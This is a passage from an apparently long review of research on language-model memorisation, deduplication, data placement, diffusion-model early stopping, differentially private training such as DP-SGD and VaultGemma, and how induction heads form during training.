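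High recall can make such a classifier useful for a short list of sensitive passages, if the developer is willing to remove many of them unnecessarily. Eichin and colleagues say that calculating the measurements for a whole training set is infeasible. They present the classifier as a check on their explanation of memorisation, not as an alternative to the 2023 forecasts.

### Switching memorisation off

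Eichin and colleagues also checked whether their measurements had identified the weights that hold the 64 memorised strings. They ranked the weights by how much each one's updates had lowered the loss on those strings, set the top-ranked weights to zero in the finished model and tested it on the strings again.

With rankings based on the run up to step 2,000, zeroing one weight in 5,000 removed nearly all of the memorised strings from the billion-parameter model's output. With rankings from later in training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough, and this raised the loss on the control strings by less than 0.1. The team left out the embeddings, which ranked highly, because zeroing them damaged the model's general ability as well as its memory.

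In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could greatly reduce the number of strings the model could recite. With one first-layer head disabled, the billion-parameter model could recite only 6 of the 64 strings. But the loss on the control strings also rose by about 0.25, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 22%. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

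These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who concluded that memorisation is too closely tied to a model's general abilities to be traced to specific weights. When they replaced a model's internal vectors for parts of the prompt, the model still produced many tokens of a memorised passage, because it could supply them from its general knowledge of language. They also found that memorised text could often be recovered by other means after attempts to delete it. Eichin and colleagues used the original prompts and tested the same strings they had used to choose the weights. Zeroing a few weights can evidently break word-for-word recall under those conditions, but a reworded prompt might still bring the text back.

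### Does later data leave a stronger trace?

Besides the text itself, its position in the training run might affect whether a model memorises it. Before their experiments, the researchers who built Pythia hypothesised that models would be more likely to memorise text seen later, because less training would follow to overwrite it. Their first results showed no effect of order.

The 2023 forecasting study relied on that null result about training order. It suggested moving sensitive passages to the beginning of a run, so that developers could test an early checkpoint for memorisation. But if order does matter, moving a passage also changes the outcome the developer is trying to forecast.

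Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, tested the idea again with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. They estimated counterfactual memorisation by comparing passages in the training data with passages that the model never trained on:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

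Here $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ is the average log-probability that checkpoint $c$ assigns to passages from training step $g$, and $\infty$ marks the passages left out of training. Suppose the average for passages from step 50,000 rises from −2.50 just before that step to −2.40 at step 95,000, while the average for unseen passages rises from −2.50 to −2.43. Of the 0.10 improvement, 0.07 is general progress and 0.03 is memorisation. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without training on either.

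Lesci and colleagues applied this to about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 unseen ones, following each Pythia model through its first pass over the data. Passages had the strongest immediate effect early in the pass, when the learning rate was high, but the models had forgotten many of them by the end. The models memorised the last passages most strongly. The learning-rate schedule is a likely reason, because large early steps change the model more in response to new text but also overwrite more of what it learned before, while small late steps overwrite less. If so, a different schedule could change how much the order of the passages matters.

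The pattern was similar across model sizes, so the 410-million-parameter model's averages over thousands of batches were a good guide to the 12-billion-parameter model's. Forecasts for individual strings from a model of the smaller size, by contrast, had a recall of only 0.401.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a way for developers to prove that someone else's model is a copy of theirs. If a model gives slightly higher probabilities to passages it saw later in training, the order of the data leaves a trace that only models descended from that training run should carry. The researchers tested for this trace by measuring the correlation between each passage's probability and its place in the training order.

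They found the trace in Pythia and in Ai2's OLMo models. As a control, they tested a Pythia model trained on nearly the same text in a different order, and its correlation with the first model's training order was close to zero. The trace also survived further training. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed arising by accident was at most about one in 100 million.

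The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten times its standard error, but with a thousand it would be indistinguishable from chance. This may help explain why the first test missed the effect, especially since it counted only memorised strings and ignored smaller changes in probability. Lesci and colleagues also suspect that the results differ because of the measurements and statistics used. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variation between passages, so knowing when a model saw a passage barely helps predict whether it will recite it.

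The position paper presents this episode as an example of how a science of training should work, because the researchers stated their hypothesis first and responded to a null result by improving their methods. Researchers who keep testing a hypothesis until they find support for it may find support for a false one. But here two teams found the effect with different methods, and the second team also found it in a different family of models.

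The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues also strongly suggests that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labelled as trained on data with near-duplicates removed was in fact trained on data that still contains them. Several memorisation studies have used this model, and any that counted duplicates in the wrong dataset would have counted too few.

### How much repetition it takes

Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data because observing a finished run cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of a passage's other properties. They trained two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on the original data, but for one copy they replaced some of the text with new passages at fixed intervals. The other copy was the control. The new passages came from web pages published after Pythia's data was collected, so the model could not have seen them already.

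When trained with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite at most about 12 tokens in a row from a passage it had seen once, and only 5 if the researchers had shuffled the words. Memorisation was weaker with larger batches, and Pythia's original training used batches eight times as large.

Huang and colleagues then examined strings that the same model appeared to have memorised during its original run. Of these, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences, or about 29 times over the whole run. They read the remaining 6% and found no clear case of memorisation from one exposure. More than half were templates, and the rest were slight variants of common text, simple patterns, or combinations of frequent phrases. The model could already produce some of these strings at checkpoints saved before it had seen them. According to the position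 paper, later experiments with the Hubble models, whose makers inserted passages into the training data a set number of times, also support the view that memorisation requires repetition.

This casts some doubt on recollection as a separate kind of memory. Many of the recollected passages in Prashanth and colleagues' study are legal or religious texts, which exist in many slightly different versions. These variants may have reinforced a passage many times even if it has few exact duplicates, which might also be why other training data does not erase it. However, Prashanth and colleagues found that rare strings with more near-matches in the data were no more likely to be memorised.

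How much a model memorises depends on its size and how far it has been trained, as well as on the number of repetitions. Huang and colleagues inserted the same passages at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, and the later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. A larger model also memorised more after 20 exposures than a smaller one did after 40. Ordinary passages were generally easier to memorise than shuffled ones, which suggests that a model stores text using what it has already learned about language, and so stores it better as it learns more.

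A 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, cited in the position paper, found that models absorbed new text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training. Biderman and colleagues suggest that three things interact: a model has less spare capacity as training goes on, it gets better at representing language, and the text it must store competes with whatever else it is learning. No one has yet combined these into a formula that uses a passage's content, number of repetitions and position in the training run to predict the chance that a model will memorise it.

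## Limiting memorisation during training

Developers can reduce how many passages a model memorises even when they cannot predict which ones. They can remove repeated text, choose when the model sees sensitive text, stop training before copying begins, or alter the training step so that no single passage has much effect. Only the last method comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Removing repeated text

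Most of the training text that language models reproduce appears many times in the data, so developers started with deduplication, which removes repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a web dataset whose makers had already removed some duplicates. The researchers wrote two tools. One deletes extra copies of any string of 50 or more tokens. The other finds nearly identical documents, such as flight advertisements that differ only in cities and dates.

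Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and the cleaned data. The models trained on cleaned data produced memorised text about a tenth as often when run without a prompt, and they predicted new text just as well. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) retested the same models and confirmed that those trained on cleaned data memorised less. But it points out that a method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as one.

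### Inserting text on purpose

To isolate the effect of repetition, Huang and colleagues inserted new passages into part of a Pythia run. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did the same over whole training runs. Their eight main models form four pairs, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text with extra passages inserted between documents.

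The inserted texts represent three risks: book and encyclopedia passages for copyright, biographies and chat logs for privacy, and benchmark questions for inflated test scores. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. They first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the texts, so that the counts would be right. Because the assignment was random, the only difference between texts that appeared 16 times and texts that never appeared should be the number of appearances. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not reduce the models' general abilities.

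One way to measure the effect is by how well membership inference attacks work, on the scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Appearances in training | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
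| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attack does little better than guessing after a text appears once in training, but it almost never fails after 64 appearances. The number of appearances needed to detect an effect depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four appearances of a Wikipedia passage were enough to detectably lower the loss on it, but the model recited measurably more of the passage only after 16. A single appearance of a test question raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

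### Diluting sensitive text and placing it early

The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every task when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion, even with the same number of appearances of each text. The risk therefore depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset, and Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text with more data.

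Dilution has limits, though. It took five times as much training here, and 64 appearances were still enough to overcome it, since the scores in the table come from the larger dataset. Larger models also memorise after fewer appearances, so a developer who collects more data to train a larger model may lose some or all of the benefit of dilution.

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, checkpoints show that the model learned them but had forgotten them by the end of training. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model that had seen them throughout the run. Data order left only faint traces in Pythia, but here it determined whether the final model had memorised the texts.

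This is good evidence that the intervention works, because the runs differ only in when the texts appeared. However, the evidence comes from a single small model size, and Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised, so other prompts might still recover some of the text. The method also requires developers to know which texts are sensitive, in which case they could leave those texts out. Placing them early makes more sense if the model learns something useful from them that it retains after forgetting the wording.

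Preventing a model from reciting a text does not always protect the people the text describes. Wei and colleagues trained some models on biographies that were reworded each time they appeared, and these models still revealed personal details. When the attacker knew only a person's name and the biography had appeared many times, the larger model revealed details more accurately after training on reworded versions than on exact copies. A deduplication tool that looks for matching strings would miss such rewordings.

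Removing text after training proved difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three methods for making their largest perturbed model forget half of the texts repeated 256 times in its training while keeping the other half. Every method also damaged the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep. This fits Biderman and colleagues' complaint about fixing problems after training. However, the result can't be compared directly with early placement, because the timing runs used a smaller model and less data.

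### Stopping a diffusion model before it copies

Many image generators are diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove random noise added to pictures. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes noise step by step. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, because the loss measures only how well it recovers those pictures. Trained models nevertheless produce mostly new pictures. A common explanation is that they are too small to store the training set.

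In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that the length of training also affects memorisation. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 pictures and checked them for quality and copying. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance from the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

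The pictures reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training photographs, $n$. Copies appeared later, after about $300n$ steps. A developer can therefore stop safely at any step $\tau$ in this range:

$$100{,}000 \lesssim \tau \lesssim 300\,n$$

The network's pictures become good after about 100,000 training steps. With 1,000 training photographs, it starts copying them at about 300,000 steps, which leaves a window of about 200,000 steps when its pictures are good but not copied. With 10,000 photographs, copying starts at about 3 million steps, and the window is about 2.9 million steps. With fewer than about 333 photographs there is no window, because the network starts copying before its pictures are good.

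Repetition does not explain why networks trained on more photographs start copying them later. It seemed to at first, because when each step used 512 photographs, the networks had seen each one about 150,000 times by the time copying began, whether there were 1,000 of them or 10,000. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation by using the whole training set in every step, so that at any given step all the networks had seen each of their photographs equally often. If repetition were the cause, they would all have started copying at the same step, but those with more photographs still started later.

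Bonnaire and colleagues think the cause is probably spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions first. A function that makes good new pictures is fairly smooth, while one that reproduces the training set changes sharply near each training picture.

They derived the two timescales in a simplified model. Its data are random vectors with $d$ entries, and its network has two layers, of which only the second learns. The training equations are then linear, and the network learns each pattern at a rate set by an eigenvalue, as it does with a fixed kernel. When the network has many more units $p$ than there are training examples, the eigenvalues that matter fall into two groups. The large ones do not depend on $n$, and they set the time at which the network generates well. The smallest eigenvalue in the other group, $\lambda_{\min}$, sets the time at which it memorises:

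$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \sim \frac{p/d}{\Delta\,\lambda_{\min}}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \approx v^2\,\frac{p}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau_{\text{mem}} \sim \frac{n}{d\,\Delta\,v^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ and $v$ depend on the noise level and the activation function but not on $n$. The number of units cancels out, and the time grows in proportion to $n$.

The theory explains why the time at which copying starts should be proportional to $n$, but the figures of 100,000 and 300 were measured on one network and change with the settings. Doubling the network's width halved the time taken to reach each stage. Most developers train diffusion models with the Adam optimiser instead of the plainer method used here, and in tests on artificial data Adam reached both stages in far fewer steps. A developer would therefore have to measure when copying starts on a small dataset and then scale up the result.

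The proportional rule also stops applying when there is enough data. With 32,768 photographs, it predicts the first copies at about 9.8 million steps, but after 11 million steps the network's loss on new photographs was still close to its loss on the training set. Above a certain dataset size, a network cannot fit every picture and does not memorise however long it trains.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025) independently found the same rule in much larger networks. They trained image models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures. They stopped training one model when copying was about to begin, and it produced its best pictures at that point, none of them copies. The training time before copying began was also proportional to dataset size when they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion and when they trained diffusion models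 on text.

In another test, Favero and colleagues trained two models, each on a different set of 2,048 faces, and had both generate pictures from the same random noise. The pictures were nearly identical until copying began, after which each model's pictures drifted towards its own training set. So before copying began, the models had learned what faces have in common and little about the particular faces in their data.

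Because two groups agree on it, this is one of the better forecasts of when a model will start to memorise. It applies to models that train on a small dataset thousands of times. Most language models see most of their text only once or a few times, and they begin to recite heavily repeated passages early in training, so the forecast does not tell a developer when to stop training one. Even for image models, it applies only to typical pictures, and a model would probably copy a heavily duplicated picture sooner.

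### Differential privacy

With deduplication, careful timing or early stopping, a developer has to test the finished model to find out what it has memorised. Differential privacy instead sets a limit before training starts. Training is random, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra example. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

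$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one example barely changes which models training is likely to produce. The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

Let $S$ be the set of all models that output a certain phone number, and suppose that $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta$ is negligible. If training without the number has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, training with it has a chance of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in a million. The limit is much weaker for outcomes that are likely anyway, because a 10% chance could rise to 74%.

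The guarantee covers a strong attacker. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, assume that the attacker has the model's weights, knows how the developer trained it, and may even control the rest of the training data. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of being in it.
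2. Compute each example's gradient separately. If it is longer than a limit $C$, clip it, which means shrinking it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the weights and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ and $B$ for the batch size, the procedure uses

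$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ for each weight. If $C = 1$, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. An unusual passage often has a large gradient, and clipping takes away most of its influence. The noise hides much of what remains. A pattern that thousands of examples share survives, because their pushes add up while a single example can contribute at most 1 to the sum.

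Step 4 keeps a running total because every training step reveals a little more about the data. Adding up what the steps reveal in a crude way makes the guarantee look far weaker than it is. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, in which each batch contains 1% of the data, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The best general method available at the time gave $\varepsilon \approx 9.34$, which would let one example make an outcome about 11,000 times as likely. Their own method, the moments accountant, gave a tighter bound for the same training and noise, with $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, or about 3.5 times as likely.

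Differential privacy comes close to design, since anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the chosen property. But this property limits how much any one example can influence the model, which does not quite guarantee that the model will never recite private information.

### Planning a private language model

The procedure divides the noise by the batch size, so larger batches reduce its effect. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects planning a training run. They trained models with up to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps, and the ratio of noise to batch size.

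For a given amount of compute, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, and it trains on much larger batches. McKenna and colleagues calculated that training with well-chosen settings uses 5 to 100 times less compute than training with their baseline settings, for similar privacy and loss. They also found that adding compute can bring almost no improvement unless the developer also adds data or accepts a larger $\varepsilon$.

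Google used a revised version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They trained the model on the data mixture of Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, for 100,000 steps in batches of about 518,000 sequences.

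The training run processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly half as many as Chinchilla's training run, for a model one seventieth the size.

The final loss was within 1% of the forecast. Google had used the scaling law to choose the settings before the run, so this was a real prediction. But as with the Chinchilla formula, an error of 1% of the total loss may be a much larger share of the part that planning can affect.

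To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million samples of training text and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. They found no exact matches and no near matches (continuations that differed from the original by at most 10%). Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. Finding no matches in a million samples is still consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a million.

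A weak model might also pass this test because it has learned too little to recite anything, and VaultGemma is much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size. The table gives percentage scores, with GPT-2, a 2019 model, included for comparison.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
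| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma and GPT-2 each lead on three of the six benchmarks they share. Lee and colleagues cite a study that extracted 604 training passages from GPT-2, so a model of roughly VaultGemma's ability can recite training text, and weakness alone is unlikely to explain VaultGemma's result. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of private training on performance, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design. That gap is by far the largest on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of individual facts.

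### Why repeated text is less protected

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence at a time. If the same text occurs in seven sequences, the procedure clips seven gradients, which together can change the model seven times as much while the noise stays the same. By a standard result called group privacy, an $\varepsilon$ for one example becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ examples, with a larger $\delta$. With seven copies, VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$ of 2 becomes 14. Since $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, the guarantee would then allow an outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance without the text to become certain with it.

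Seven copies is realistic, because Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues included some documents in the training mixture up to seven times to give better sources more weight, although they used most sources fewer than three times. They state that the guarantee treats the copies as separate examples. Copies of a text from different websites also count separately. The limit describes the worst case, and the real risk may be much lower, since the test found no memorisation. But the test sampled the sources evenly instead of concentrating on repeated text. A developer can strengthen the protection by removing duplicates before private training.

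The same reasoning applies to facts. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Private training is useful because the model can still learn common facts it should know, such as the capital of France. But the guarantee gives little protection to someone whose address appears on fifty web pages. When each piece of data belongs to a known user, they recommend user-level privacy, which limits the effect of everything one person contributed.

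### What privacy costs in accuracy

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private models make up false facts in place of the rare ones they cannot learn. A model that left those facts out could still be reliable. The researchers asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used a second model to split each article into single claims and check them against the real article.

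On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model with the same data mixture as VaultGemma and twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data was collected before the real articles were written. VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles, yet it was only about as accurate on their subjects as GPT-2. It did better than GPT-2 on articles about AI products, with 43.2% against 27.7%, but most of those products did not exist when GPT-2 was trained.

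Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned one model, GPT-J, on new articles with different levels of privacy, which gives a better-controlled comparison. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims on the AI articles were correct. The share was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon = 8$, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ the model seems to have learned no usable facts from the new articles. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what it already knew.

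The automatic checker did not always agree with human judges, but the judges found the same trend. In the better articles, they rated 54% of claims as supported by the source after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 16$.

The usual measure of success, how well a model predicts text, would not have revealed this. On many of the science topics, the private model with $\varepsilon = 16$ predicted the text better on average than the ordinary model, but the articles it generated were less accurate. An accurate forecast of a private model's loss, like the one for VaultGemma, therefore gives little indication of how often the model will state falsehoods.

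Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens the model's predictions. Private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, and on unfamiliar subjects the ranking of those tokens also changed, so a wrong name could rank above the right one. The researchers present this only as a possible mechanism.

To test how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it, they also trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data, repeating some facts more than others. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all, and with $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less it learned none at any frequency they tried. These thresholds probably do not apply to a model like VaultGemma, which was trained with enormous batches and learned some facts at $\varepsilon = 2$. But the results suggest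 that private training on a small dataset, such as one hospital's records, may teach a model very few new facts.

Even so, some later work on private training concerns fine-tuning, which costs far less than private pretraining. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a model that completes programmers' code, so that the model can adapt to a company's code without revealing it. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a way to fine-tune Gemma models with the software library that Google used for VaultGemma. Private fine-tuning protects only the data added at that stage, so the guarantee does not cover, for example, a phone number that the original model memorised during pretraining.

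## How internal mechanisms form during training

A developer can limit memorisation without knowing what happens inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network and try to work out the computation it performs, as a programmer might work out what an undocumented program does. Most study finished models, but a smaller group tracks how the structures found in those models develop during training.

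### Features, circuits and a causal test

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as whether a word is a person's name. It may correspond to one neuron or to a direction in the network's internal vectors. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define a circuit as the smallest part of a model that reproduces the whole model's behaviour on a task. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They test a proposed circuit as follows:

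1. Run the model on the sentence and record how far its score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John".
2. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. Run the model again and save its internal values.
3. Run the original sentence once more, but replace the values on every connection outside the circuit with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the model still prefers "Mary".

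Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 5 points above "John". Tigges and colleagues require a circuit to keep 80% of the model's performance, so it must still score "Mary" at least 4 points above "John". Their circuits contain at most 5% of the model's connections, so nearly all the others carry misleading values during the test.

A circuit that passes the test is enough to do the task on the sentences tested, but it may leave out parts that matter on other sentences. Researchers have no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

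### How an induction head completes a pattern

The mechanism that researchers have followed most closely through training is the induction head, an attention head that completes "A B … A" with "B". Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the model can predict "Dursley" in four steps:

1. At "Dursley", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the vector for "Dursley". The vector now records that "Mrs" came before.
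2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, the induction head, computes a query from the current token.
3. The head compares this query with the keys of earlier tokens. The key for "Dursley" contains the information from step 1, so it matches, and the head attends to "Dursley".
4. The head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises its probability as the next word.

Step 3 depends on the result of step 1, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form this circuit. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, whereas the word-pair statistics that models learn early on only help with common pairs.

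Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads using a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and makes that token more likely. Models can implement this behaviour in different ways. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an early head passes on the position of the earlier copy and a later head attends one place further along.

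### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th, and tracked this number over one training run for each of 34 transformers.

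In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of the run. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads also formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the loss curve had a small bump in that period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

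The changes on individual words also fit. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also had causal evidence for small models. Removing the induction heads from those without MLP layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. When the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. For their largest models they had no removal tests and only about 15 checkpoints per run, and they call that evidence correlational. Another possible explanation for the timing is that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful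 mechanisms at the same time. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise distinguishes evidence based on timing from the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

Later work has examined why induction heads form when they do. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a network's activity fixed during training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that its weights move within only 19 dimensions during training, three of which accounted for the formation of the induction head. The time until the head formed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling a long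 context should roughly quadruple that time. A researcher can calculate this time before a run, though so far only for a toy task.

### In-context learning can fade

Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning rose and then stayed level, but in some settings longer training removes the ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues gave transformers eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, and a ninth image to label. Each character had the same label throughout training, and the eight examples always included the correct label, so a model could either copy the answer from the examples or store every character's label in its weights.

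To find out which it was doing, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each test sequence, so that it could get the answer only from the examples. Accuracy rose well above chance and later fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up found no decline because it stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

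Deeper models lost the ability about as fast as shallow ones. The decline was slower when there were more kinds of character to learn, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Developers often train small models for much longer than the optimum calculated from scaling laws, to get a capable model that is cheap to run. These results suggest that such a model may lose abilities it has acquired even while its loss is falling.

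In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer model. A hybrid strategy replaced copying. The model recalled which label belonged to a character but could use that knowledge only if the label appeared somewhere among the examples.

To locate the change, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints hardly altered their behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. Holding the first layer at its state from one checkpoint kept the behaviour at that stage. The change had happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own. The induction heads in the second layer were still there, but they were now part of the new strategy.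 A researcher who examined only the second layer of the finished model could easily have mistaken what it did.

There is some evidence of fading in models of ordinary text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) examined the MultiBERTs, language models trained with different seeds. Early in training, they could work out the part of speech of random tokens from the surrounding sentence, but they later lost much of this ability. The Pythia models, however, kept getting better at learning from examples in the prompt until the end of training, so in-context learning does not always fade. Fading may be most likely when a model can store all the answers it needs, which would fit the slower decline with more characters.

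### Other heads matter more in larger models

The Pythia result comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output carries a compact description of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

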